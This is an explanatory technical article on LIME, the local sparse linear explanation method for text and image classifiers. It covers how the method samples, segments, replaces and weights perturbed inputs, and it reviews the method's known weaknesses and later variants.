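# Explaining text and image classifiers with local sparse linear models (LIME)

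## What the method explains and how it runs

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning classifier. For a text, it produces a short list of words, each with a number that estimates how much the word raised or lowered the probability of a given class. For an image, it produces a handful of regions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and by 2020 it was among the most popular of its kind.

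A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, and most classifiers do this by computing a probability for each class. A spam filter might return 0.97 for "spam" and 0.03 for "not spam". LIME explains the probability of one chosen class. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) points out that this turns a classification problem into regression, the prediction of a number. If several classes are of interest, each gets its own explanation.

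LIME treats the classifier, written f, as a black box: it feeds f inputs and uses only the probabilities that f returns. According to the documentation of the developers' Python package, LIME, the user supplies a function that takes a list of texts and returns a table of probabilities, with a row for each text and a column for each class. Any classifier that can be wrapped in such a function will work, such as a neural network or a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined).

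LIME imitates the black box with a linear model, which starts from a base number, the intercept, and adds a fixed coefficient for every word present in the text. The standard way to find the coefficients is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the linear model's outputs and the observed outputs. Weighted least squares multiplies each squared gap by a weight, so a gap of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum at full weight and 0.005 at half weight. This makes the fit tighter where the weights are high. A linear model is sparse when most of its coefficients are zero, which leaves only a few words for a person to read.

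### Why high test accuracy was not enough

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. This score is a good guide only if those examples resemble the data the classifier will handle in use. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways they may differ. First, information that would be missing or meaningless in practice can leak into the data, as in a medical data set where the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the class to be predicted. Second, the data in use may differ from the training data, a problem known as dataset shift. A held-out set from the same source as the training data has the same defects, so the score stays high.

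Their main example uses 20 newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. They trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes, to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism by the words in them. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. However, the LIME explanation of one prediction prominently featured "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting", which is part of the message header, occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. Deleting the headers would not have fixed the problem, because the classifier also relied on the names of prolific posters. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, with 819 pages in each class, its accuracy was 57.3%, where random guessing would average 50%.

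The developers' April 2016 blog post *LIME* gives a similar example with a different classifier, a random forest of 500 trees with 92.4% test accuracy, and shows how to interpret the weights. The forest gave one newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for atheism. The explanation assigned weights of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", the name of a newsgroup protocol. If the linear approximation is accurate, deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the blog post reports a result close to that. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this type of explanation in the same way.

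LIME identifies the words that affected the classifier's output. A person has to notice that "Posting" is irrelevant, because LIME never uses the post's true label and contains no knowledge of religion or email headers.

### The requirements and the objective

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation should be interpretable, which they say depends on the reader's limits as well as the form of the model. A linear model with thousands of non-zero coefficients doesn't meet this standard, even though each coefficient is easy to read. For the same reason, an explanation may have to use different units from the classifier's inputs. A classifier may work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, while the explanation refers to the words themselves.

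An explanation should also have local fidelity, meaning that it matches the classifier's behaviour near the input being explained. A word that matters across the whole data set may be irrelevant to one prediction, and vice versa. An explanation that matched the classifier everywhere would generally have to be as complicated as the classifier itself. The method should also be model-agnostic, so that it works on any classifier, including future ones. It also selects a small, varied set of predictions for the user to inspect along with their explanations, which is meant to give some view of the model as a whole.

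The explanation of an input x is then the model g, from a family G of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f is the black-box model, reduced to the probability it gives to one class.
- g is the surrogate model, the simple model that imitates f near x. It works on a presence vector z, a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of x remain in an altered copy.
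- G is the set of surrogates under consideration. It could contain decision trees or lists of rules; Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models.
- π is the proximity weight. It is large for altered copies close to x and small for distant ones.
- L is the loss, a measure of how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood that π defines.
- Ω is a measure of the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model.

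For the loss they take the weighted sum of squares, which in this notation is

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the altered copies and f(z) is the black box's output on the copy that z describes. (The 2016 paper keeps two symbols, z′ for the presence vector and z for the altered input itself.)

Ribeiro and colleagues set a fixed limit of K words on an explanation, although the general formula allows accuracy to be weighed against simplicity. They do this by setting Ω to zero for any explanation with at most K words and to infinity for anything longer. As Christoph Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *LIME*, the procedure in practice minimises only the loss, and the user decides the complexity. A user who asks for six words gets a six-word explanation, whether or not six words are enough to describe what the classifier is doing.

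Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of these choices. First, the chosen parts can't describe some kinds of behaviour. For example, no list of image regions will explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Second, if f is highly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no linear model that approximates it well. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits f on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

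### The steps in order

For one input and one class, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are its distinct words; for an image they are superpixels, patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
2. Draw N presence vectors at random, each of which keeps some parts and switches off the rest.
3. Turn each vector back into a real text or image, known as a perturbed sample, by deleting the switched-off words or greying out the switched-off patches.
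4. Run the black-box model on every perturbed sample and record the probability of the chosen class.
5. Give each sample a proximity weight according to how much of the original it retains.
6. Select at most K parts for the explanation. The 2016 paper does this with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero.
7. Fit a linear model on the selected parts by weighted least squares, and show its coefficients to the user.

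Step 4 takes most of the computing time, since the classifier has to run N times for each explanation. The size of the training data doesn't affect this time. With N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for Inception, Google's image network.

Molnar works through a case small enough to follow by eye. The black box is a deep decision tree that detects spam among YouTube comments, and it gives a spam probability of 0.99 to the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". Five of the perturbed samples look like this, counting the smiley as a word:

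| Perturbed sample | Share of words kept | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.57 | 0.17 |

Molnar uses the share of words kept as the proximity weight, a simpler rule than LIME's own. The weights hardly matter in this example because a linear model with an intercept of 0.17, a coefficient of 0.82 for "channel!" and zero for every other word reproduces all five rows exactly. Linear models rarely match real classifiers this well, and when none fits all the samples, the weights determine which samples the model fits best.

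LIME explains image classifications in the same way. In O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction for a general technical audience, the developers explain a picture that Inception labels "tree frog", with "pool table" and "balloon" as less likely labels. The regions that contribute most to "tree frog" are mainly the frog's face. For "pool table", the developers point to the frog's hands and eyes, which look somewhat like billiard balls on a green background. The developers supplied this interpretation themselves, since the regression gives only the regions and their coefficients.

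### Earlier methods and what LIME added

Most of the ideas behind LIME existed before 2016. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik treated a neural network as a black box they could query. Their algorithm, TREPAN, generates inputs, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a single decision tree to imitate the whole network. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network agree, and measured between 85.7% and 95.9% on four data sets. Imitating an entire model with one tree is much more ambitious than fitting a linear model around one input, and it becomes hard with text, where a classifier may use tens of thousands of words.

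Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) later explained individual predictions in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They used the gradient of the class probability, which measures how fast the probability changes as each input feature increases slightly. In a model that predicts whether molecules cause mutations, a chemical group called an epoxide generally pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic". But almost all the steroids containing an epoxide had gradients just below zero, in line with what chemists already knew about them. A ranking of features over the whole data set would have hidden this exception for steroids.

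Ribeiro and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. One is that it approximates the classifier globally, which makes it less accurate near any one input. This is only partly fair, because Baehrens and colleagues approximate the whole classifier only when it has no usable gradient. Otherwise they differentiate the model itself, so the result is exact. The other objection is that gradients are close to zero where the classifier is confident. This one holds, and Baehrens and colleagues concede that their explanation vanishes where the probability is flat. LIME reduces the problem by removing whole words, a larger change than the tiny one a gradient measures, but does not eliminate it. In Molnar's example, the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy" gets a coefficient of zero for every word listed, because no deletion changes the prediction.

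Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, also showed why removing features one at a time is not enough. The expression "1 OR 1" is true, and is still certain to be true if either value alone is hidden, so a method that hides one value at a time would assign no importance to either. They instead consider every subset of the features and divide the change in the prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. With both values hidden, the chance of "true" is 3/4, so knowing them adds 1/4, and each value receives 1/8. Because the number of subsets doubles with every additional feature, they estimate the shares by sampling. LIME also switches off many parts at once, but calculates their weights by regression.

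*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) explains a document's classification without scores, using a minimal set of words whose removal changes the predicted class. For example, a web page is classified as adult content because removing six words, including "welcome", "enter" and "adult", would make the classifier label it harmless. Martens and Provost argued that a vector of scores over thousands of words is of little use to a manager who wants to know why a particular page was blocked. LIME uses scores but limits their number to address this objection.

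LIME's main novelty in 2016 was combining a regression on randomly deleted versions of the input, weighted towards the original, with explanations of fixed length built from parts a person can recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues also write that no earlier model-agnostic method explicitly allowed for the limits of human readers. That overstates the difference, since Craven and Shavlik limited tree size to keep their trees comprehensible, and set the limit at 15 internal nodes in their experiments.

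LIME refers to both the procedure in the 2016 paper and the developers' software package, which differ in some details. The paper selects words with Lasso, but the package by default selects them another way and then fits them with ridge regression, a variant of least squares that penalises large coefficients. The package also measures the distance between images differently. Mardaoui and Garreau analyse the October 2020 version of the package and leave out word selection, so their theorems apply to a slightly different procedure from the one in the paper.

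## Switching words and image regions off

The classifier receives only the perturbed sample, and the regression receives only the presence vector, so each vector has to stand for one definite input. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) formally requires the mapping between inputs and vectors to be one-to-one in both directions. LIME breaks this rule when it explains a row of a table. A part may then be a range such as "age 30 to 40", which doesn't determine the age, so LIME draws an age from the range at random. Two copies with the same vector can then get different outputs, and the regression can't account for the difference because the vector doesn't include the exact age. With texts and images, the vector determines which words disappear and which patches change.

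### Words and word positions

By default, the package treats each distinct word of a text as one part, and switching a word off deletes every occurrence of it. The package splits the text at anything other than a letter, digit or underscore, so "don't" becomes "don" and "t" unless the user supplies another rule. It can also treat each word position as a separate part. It then replaces each switched-off word with a mask word, UNKWORDZ, so the number of words stays the same.

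The sentence "not bad at first, but bad later" has seven words, six of them distinct. The two schemes treat it as follows.

| Scheme | Parts | Switched off | Text sent to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 6 | "bad" | not at first, but later |
| Word positions | 7 | first "bad" | not UNKWORDZ at first, but bad later |
| Word positions | 7 | second "bad" | not bad at first, but UNKWORDZ later |

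Under the first scheme, "bad" gets a single coefficient, even if it appears in both a mild compliment and a complaint. This loses nothing if the classifier ignores word order, because such a classifier treats both uses the same. Using positions allows a word to matter the first time it appears but not the second. The LIME package documentation recommends positions only for classifiers that use order in some way, such as through pairs of adjacent words, and for explanations in terms of single characters.

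Word order is also the reason for using a mask word. Deleting "bad" puts "not" next to "at", a pair that isn't in the original sentence, and a classifier that uses word pairs may react to the new pair as well as to the missing word. A mask word keeps the other words in place. The drawback is that the mask string means nothing to the classifier, but the user can replace it with something more suitable, such as the mask symbol used in training some language models.

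Sokol and Flach (2020) argue in *LIMEtree* that text suits this kind of method better than images. Many text classifiers accept input of any length, so LIME can actually remove a word, and they conclude that the removal doesn't bias the explanation. That conclusion is right for a classifier that only checks which words are present, because any subset of the words is an ordinary input to it. But it is too strong for a classifier that depends on grammar, since a sentence with half its words missing is unlike most sentences in the training data.

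Both schemes limit explanations to words in the text. If a filter gives a comment a low spam probability because the comment has no link, coefficients for the words present cannot express that reason.

### How quickshift finds superpixels

LIME switches off groups of pixels, called superpixels, because a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels and changing one rarely affects the prediction. By default, it forms the superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift.

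Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe quickshift as a search for density peaks. The algorithm treats each pixel as a point in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions for colour and two for position in the image. Pixels with similar colours and neighbouring positions are close together in this space. The algorithm estimates the density of points around each pixel and links the pixel to a nearby one where the density is higher. Following these links from any pixel leads to a local peak, and all the pixels that lead to the same peak form one superpixel.

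The user can control the number and size of the patches only indirectly, through settings such as the maximum length of a link. The package draws a new random seed for each segmentation unless the user fixes one, so two runs on the same photograph can produce different patches.

Other algorithms give more control. SLIC starts from a regular grid of centres, and the user chooses how many. It assigns each pixel to the nearest centre by colour and position, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. Watershed algorithms treat the image as a landscape in which sharp changes of brightness are ridges, and flood it from chosen starting points until the pools meet. The package accepts any of these in place of quickshift.

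None of these algorithms uses information about what the picture shows. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that a single superpixel can contain parts of different objects, and LIME gives them one shared coefficient.

### How the segmentation changes the explanation

The choice of segmentation algorithm can change which region LIME ranks highest. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a network to detect malaria in images of blood cells, with 96.4% test accuracy. In 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, each with one visible sign of the parasite, they marked that sign by hand. They measured the overlap between the marked area and the superpixel with the highest coefficient as the shared area divided by the combined area. Quickshift with default settings scored 0.52 on average. Tuned quickshift reached 0.89,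 SLIC 0.96 and a compact form of watershed 0.98.

These numbers overstate the gap between algorithms, because Schallner and colleagues tuned the settings to maximise this same score. Changing the settings raised quickshift's score from 0.52 to 0.89, so settings can matter as much as the algorithm. A high overlap means only that the explanation highlights the region a person identified as the parasite. If the network relied on some other part of the cell, an accurate explanation would score low.

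Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, used a score that depends on the classifier instead. They covered an image step by step, once starting with the pixels that an explanation ranks lowest and once with those it ranks highest, and took the difference in the average class probability. A good explanation gives a large difference. They tested over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and attribution formula on three networks and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Replacing a 7 × 7 grid with SLIC, started from the same number of centres, raised the score of LIME's regression from 15.0% to 17.4%. Replacing the regression with any of three rival formulas, with the segmentation unchanged, changed the score by less than one percentage point. Much research on explanation methods compares formulas, but this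 evidence suggests that segmentation deserves at least as much attention.

SLIC doesn't outperform a grid on every type of image. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier of scanned office documents, using pages from three easily confused classes (invoices, budgets and forms). Superpixel algorithms group pixels by colour, which makes little sense on a black-and-white page, and they cut through lines of text and tables. Telnoff and colleagues compared superpixels with a plain grid and with boxes that character-recognition software drew around the text. They measured how well the rankings of parts agreed between repeated runs (1 means identical rankings) and how much of the variation in the classifier's output the linear model reproduced (R², where 1 means all of it).

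| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to parts that match the structure of a document, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 4 × 4 grid ignores the structure and gave the most repeatable rankings. The grid has only 16 parts, and fewer coefficients are easier to estimate. When Telnoff's team combined the text boxes with progressively finer grids for the rest of the page, agreement fell to 0.62, below SLIC's.

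Many of these documents carry identification codes that differ between classes, a known flaw in the data that classifiers learn to use as a shortcut. In a sample of 60 documents, the text-box explanations ranked the code first in 15. For those 15, SLIC placed the code among the top five regions only five times. In the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, so someone looking only at the top five regions would have missed the shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues think the superpixels merged the small code with the blank paper around it. The comparison favours text boxes because it includes only documents where they ranked the code first, and so leaves out any where only SLIC found it.

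Very small patches cause a different problem. Neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, so smaller patches are more uniform in colour. Replacing such patches with their average colours only gives a coarser version of the same picture.

#### Learned segmentation

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduced DSEG-LIME, a newer approach that segments the image with Segment Anything, a neural network trained to outline objects.

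1. The model outlines everything it can find, including objects within objects, such as a car and its door.
2. DSEG-LIME discards outlines of fewer than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with the door below the car.
3. It takes the top level of the tree as the parts and assigns any leftover pixels to the nearest part.
4. LIME runs as usual. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME splits the highest-scoring parts into the smaller ones below them and runs LIME again.

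Knab and colleagues tested the first level of DSEG-LIME on 100 ImageNet photographs against quickshift, SLIC, watershed and one other algorithm, all adjusted to produce a similar number of parts (about 21 per image). Removing the highlighted regions changed the network's prediction for 72 photographs, compared with 33 to 44 for the other algorithms. Other measures were less favourable. Keeping only the highlighted regions preserved the prediction for 77 photographs, compared with 79 for watershed. DSEG-LIME also did worse than SLIC and watershed when regions were removed gradually under standard LIME. Its explanations were less compact too, so its lead in the first test may come partly from removing more of the picture.

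In a survey, 87 participants rated DSEG-LIME's explanations 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the next best algorithm. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may still not reflect how the model works. People naturally divide an image into whole objects, but a network may rely on a texture or a corner of the background. The researchers also found that DSEG-LIME can do worse than older algorithms when finding meaningful regions takes specialist knowledge.

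#### The sepia photograph

No segmentation lets LIME explain the "retro" classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues mention. Suppose its probability depends only on the share of the picture that is sepia. If LIME replaces a patch with its average colour, the patch stays brownish. Every perturbed sample is then as sepia as the original, so the probability never changes and every coefficient is zero. If LIME uses grey instead, each replaced patch removes a little sepia, so each patch gets a small positive coefficient in proportion to its area. The explanation then highlights the largest patches, whatever they show.

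In both cases the regression works correctly, but the reason for the prediction is a property of the whole image, and the list of parts has no entry for it. If the list had an entry for "colour", which LIME could switch off by turning the photograph black and white, the explanation would reveal the reason. But someone would have to suspect that colour mattered before adding that entry.

### What replaces a missing region

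Most image classifiers require a complete image of fixed size, so LIME can't simply delete a patch as it deletes a word. It needs a replacement. For every pixel u in patch j, the new value is

z_j · x(u) + (1 − z_j) · r(u)

where x(u) is the original value, r(u) is the replacement value, and z_j is 1 if the patch stays and 0 if it goes. The 2016 paper uses grey for r. The package by default uses the patch's own mean colour, and lets the user choose a fixed colour through an option called "hide_color", for which the documentation's only explanation is "TODO".

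A flaw of the default is that switching off a patch does nothing if the patch has the same colour throughout. In that case, r(u) equals x(u), so the new value is x(u) whether z_j is 1 or 0.

In a made-up example, a photograph has two patches, a bird and a sky with a uniform brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier ignores the bird and gives "outdoors" a probability of 0.9 if the sky patch is brighter than 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise.

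| Sky | Bird | Probability, mean colour | Probability, black |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| on | off | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| off | on | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| off | off | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With the mean colour, the best linear model is a constant 0.9, and the sky gets a coefficient of zero although it alone decides the prediction. With black, the sky's coefficient is 0.8. The mean colour also breaks the one-to-one rule from *bLIMEy*, because the first and third rows are different vectors for the same image. A fixed colour avoids this failure, but black would not hide a night sky. More generally, Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a region can get a coefficient near zero when its replacement resembles it, even if the region is important to the prediction.

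Sokol and Flach found the same sensitivity in a real network. Inception gave a photograph of a dog in the snow an 83% probability of "Eskimo dog". They divided the photograph into 11 patches and covered all but the one with the highest coefficient. The probability of "Eskimo dog" was still 77% when they covered the patches with their mean colours, but only 9% when they used black, which made "Siberian husky" the top prediction at 59%. The two most important patches also swapped places between the two explanations, although Sokol and Flach used the same presence vectors for both. They also point out that replacing patches of snow with their mean colours produces an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. LIME would therefore tend to understate any effect of the snow.

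Covering a region may also leave its outline. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. An Inception network identified the bird correctly in 92.3% of the original photographs. After the removal it was still right in the following shares of cases:

| Filling | Correct |
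|---|---|
| Blurred version of the bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur hides objects poorly. In a separate test on 2,000 images, blurring the entire picture still left the original class with an average probability of 0.32. The low figure for noise is harder to interpret, because noise may hide the bird best or may disrupt the network so badly that it would fail to recognise anything. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the same ambiguity underlies the main objection to LIME's altered images.

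### The objection from unnatural inputs

An image classifier is trained on whole photographs, so its training doesn't determine what it should output for a photograph with grey holes in it. If the probability of a class falls when LIME covers a patch, the patch may have contained evidence for the class, or the hole itself may have lowered the probability. Either way, the regression attributes the entire fall to the missing patch.

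Agarwal and Nguyen show how large the effect can be. A network gave one photograph a 0.83 probability of "freight car". Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.39. In a LIME sample that left the car visible and greyed out the surroundings, the probability was 0.003. They also collected 100,000 of LIME's grey samples, 500 for each of 200 photographs. For about 20.5% of these, the network's most likely label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a frilled grey mushroom), three labels out of a thousand. When most samples get a probability near zero regardless of which patches are missing, the regression has little variation from which to estimate each patch's effect.

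The classifier does produce these outputs, and a linear model may describe them accurately. The dispute is over whether the classifier's behaviour on damaged pictures explains its prediction for the undamaged one. A small difference in behaviour between the two would matter little, but in the freight car case the difference is so large that the coefficients would mostly describe how the classifier responds to the damage.

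The proximity weights don't fully solve this problem. They give heavily damaged copies less influence, but even a lightly damaged copy can differ from a natural image in ways that affect the classifier. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a single grey square across 1,000 photographs, and even when it lay outside the object, it changed the probability by 0.09 on average. With generated content in the square, the change was 0.04.

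A better choice of colour doesn't solve the problem either. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight fixed rules, including black, the mean colour of the whole image and the mean colour of the neighbouring patches. Some helped in particular cases, but on a photograph the network labelled "band-aid", none led LIME to rank the plaster as the most important region.

The gap between natural and altered inputs is also a security weakness, because a developer can exploit it to make a biased classifier look harmless.

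### Generated replacements

The most direct answer to the objection is to make the altered images look natural. Agarwal and Nguyen's variant, LIME-G, fills the removed regions using DeepFill instead of covering them with grey patches. DeepFill is an inpainter, a neural network that fills holes in a picture with plausible content. The other steps of LIME stay the same. With this change, the labels of the altered images were spread almost evenly over the classes, and "jigsaw puzzle" was no longer overrepresented.

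The explanations improved less than the images did. Agarwal and Nguyen drew a box around the highlighted region and counted how often it failed to match the labelled object. The error fell from 28.05% with LIME to 26.55% with LIME-G. They also erased pixels in order of importance and measured the average probability that remained (lower is better). This fell from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet and from 0.192 to 0.158 on a collection of scenes. The two methods tied on a third measure. The erasing test sets pixels to a constant value, so it evaluates LIME-G using the kind of unnatural image LIME-G was meant to avoid.

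Lindl and colleagues repeated the idea with a newer inpainter, LaMa, and called their method LILI. They compared it with LIME-G and with LIME's use of mean colours by explaining Inception's predictions on ImageNet photographs. To measure realism, they made five altered versions of each of 10,000 photographs and compared the network's internal features on the altered and real images. The other tests used 100 photographs each. In the saliency test, they cropped the smallest rectangle around the highlighted regions and enlarged it to the size of the full image. The score is better when the rectangle is small and the network still assigns it to the right class.

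| Measure | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency score, no mask expansion (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.64 | −1.77 |
| Agreement over ten runs (1 is complete) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Seconds per explanation, no mask expansion | 4.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

By this measure, LILI's images are far more realistic than the others, and DeepFill's are less realistic than those that use plain mean colours. The gain in the saliency score is small compared with the variation between photographs, since the middle half of each method's scores spans more than one point.

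The results on stability contradict the earlier work. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME-G's explanations varied less between runs than LIME's, but Lindl and colleagues found that they varied more. The two teams used different networks and measures of agreement, but the most important difference may be how LIME filled the hidden regions. Agarwal and Nguyen compared LIME-G with grey patches, which push many probabilities to near zero, so the regression fits noise. Lindl and colleagues compared it with mean colours, which preserve much more of the picture. If this difference explains the conflict, generated filling is more stable than a harsh fixed replacement such as grey, but less stable than a mild one such as the mean colour.

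Inpainters can also put back what was supposed to be removed. In one of Lindl and colleagues' examples, the switched-off region held three rose hips, but slivers of them remained at its edge, and LaMa used these to reconstruct the fruit realistically. This complicates the realism score, since an inpainter that restored every hidden object would do very well on it. To prevent this, they extend each hole a few pixels beyond the edge of the superpixel. With an extension of three pixels, the average saliency score improved to −1.82, but with eight it worsened to −1.69. Extended holes overlap neighbouring superpixels, so switching off one damages others that the presence vector lists as intact.

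The content of a filled patch also depends on which other patches are missing. If an object covers two superpixels, the inpainter may complete the object from the visible half when only one is off, but paint background when both are off. Switching a superpixel off can therefore have a different effect in each sample, which a linear model with one coefficient per part can't represent. Lindl and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the lower stability. Removing the background can also cause problems. When Agarwal and Nguyen did this and kept only a bird, DeepFill filled the surroundings with feathers and beaks.

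Even a perfect inpainter could keep LIME from detecting which regions a classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. If LIME hides the snow, an inpainter that has learned what usually surrounds a husky will paint more snow. The probability stays high, so LIME gives the snow no weight, just as it gives none to a uniform sky replaced by its own mean colour. A grey patch would have revealed the classifier's reliance on snow, but would also have produced an image unlike any in the classifier's training data.

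## Drawing samples and weighting them by distance

The sampling rule and the proximity weight together define the neighbourhood that LIME explains. A presence vector that LIME draws ten times at a weight of 0.1 affects the regression as much as one that it draws once at full weight. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, prove a general version of this. On average, minimising LIME's weighted loss is the same as minimising an unweighted loss on samples drawn with probability

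q(z) = p(z) · π(z) / Z

where p(z) is the probability that LIME draws the vector z, π(z) is its proximity weight, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If p(z) is practically zero for every vector close to the original, no choice of weights can bring those vectors into the explanation.

### Two sampling rules

Ribeiro and colleagues describe sampling every kind of input by choosing at random how many parts to draw, then choosing that many parts at random. Their LIME package does this only for text. For a text with d distinct words, it picks a number from 1 to d, each equally likely, and removes that many randomly chosen words. For images, it keeps each superpixel independently with probability 1/2. In both cases the first sample is the unaltered original.

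Both rules switch off about half the parts on average, but their spreads are very different. In an image with 60 superpixels, an average of 60 × 1/2 = 30 are switched off, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 1/2 × 1/2), or about 3.9. About 97% of samples have between 22 and 38 superpixels off. The chance that six or fewer are off is about one in 20 billion, so apart from the original, LIME will almost never test an image that is at least 90% intact.

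In a text with 60 distinct words, by contrast, a tenth of the samples are missing six words or fewer. Out of 4,999 altered samples, about 83 are missing exactly one word, and about the same number have no words left.

The rules also differ in how often two given parts survive together. Coin flips are independent, so two given superpixels both survive in a quarter of the samples. Two given words of a 60-word text both survive in about 32% of samples, because a sample that keeps one of them usually keeps many others.

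### From distance to weight

Ribeiro and colleagues define the proximity weight as

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the sample and the original, and σ is the kernel width. They suggest cosine distance for text and ordinary straight-line distance for images. The package uses cosine distance for both, and its formula has an extra factor of two:

π(z) = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

The default width is ν = 0.25, which corresponds to σ ≈ 0.35 in the first formula.

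Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The package computes it from the presence vectors, which makes it easy to work out:

1. The original is a vector of d ones, so its length is √d.
2. A sample with s parts switched off has d − s ones, so its length is √(d − s).
3. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up gives d − s.
4. The cosine is this sum divided by both lengths, (d − s) / (√d · √(d − s)), which simplifies to √((d − s)/d).
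5. If t = s/d is the fraction switched off, the distance is D = 1 − √(1 − t).

The weight therefore depends only on how many parts are off, as Mardaoui and Garreau point out. The table gives the weight for the default width, a narrower one, and a wider one.

| Fraction off (t) | Distance (D) | Weight, ν = 0.1 | Weight, ν = 0.25 | Weight, ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
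| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.000004 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | practically 0 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The distance depends on how many parts are off, not on which ones. Removing "not" from "not bad at first" gives the same distance from the original as removing "at", and a superpixel that covers half of a photograph counts the same as one that covers a fiftieth.

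Some later variants measure distance differently. *LIME-LLM* (2026) averages two similarities, one based on shared words and one on sentence embeddings, which reflect meaning. Its formula has no width to set, but it can reduce the weight of a change that reverses a sentence's meaning, which may be the most informative test of a sentiment classifier. *LEMON* (2026) is designed for models that take several kinds of input at once, such as an image with a caption. It calculates the fraction switched off separately for each kind, then combines the results using adjustable weights.

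### What the neighbourhood contains

With 60 superpixels, nearly all samples have between 22 and 38 of them switched off. At the default width, the weight falls only from 0.72 to 0.29 across that range, so the weighting lowers the average number switched off only from 30 to about 29. An explanation of an image therefore mostly describes how the classifier treats images with about half their superpixels missing.

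Text explanations stay closer to the original because the sampling rule produces some lightly altered copies, which receive more weight. For a 60-word text, the weighting lowers the average share of missing words from about half to about 30%. Copies missing at most a tenth of the words receive about a fifth of the total weight.

Narrowing the kernel doesn't solve the problem for images. At ν = 0.1, the weighted average is still about 26 of 60 superpixels turned off. At ν = 0.05, the original image has a weight of 1, while the other 999 images have a combined weight of about 0.03. The regression then effectively has one data point, which is too few to estimate any coefficient.

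Gaudel and colleagues observed this collapse when they used LIME to explain a random forest trained on a table of wine measurements. At a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Increasing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. They attribute the collapse to LIME sampling and weighting in separate steps, so that the width has no effect on which samples it draws.

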